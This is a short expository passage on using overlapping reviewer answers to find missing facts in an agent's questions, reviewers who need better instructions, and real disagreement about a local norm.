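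Disagreements between reviewers can be detected only if two people answer some of the same questions. Suppose the second reviewer reverses the first on 30 of 100 shared questions. If that number falls to 5 when the agent adds who owns the lantern to the question, the agent had left out a necessary fact. If one reviewer accounts for most of the reversals, that person may need better instructions, or may know something about the local norm that the others don't. If the reversals persist no matter who answers, people disagree about the norm itself, and the agent shouldn't store either answer as the correct one.
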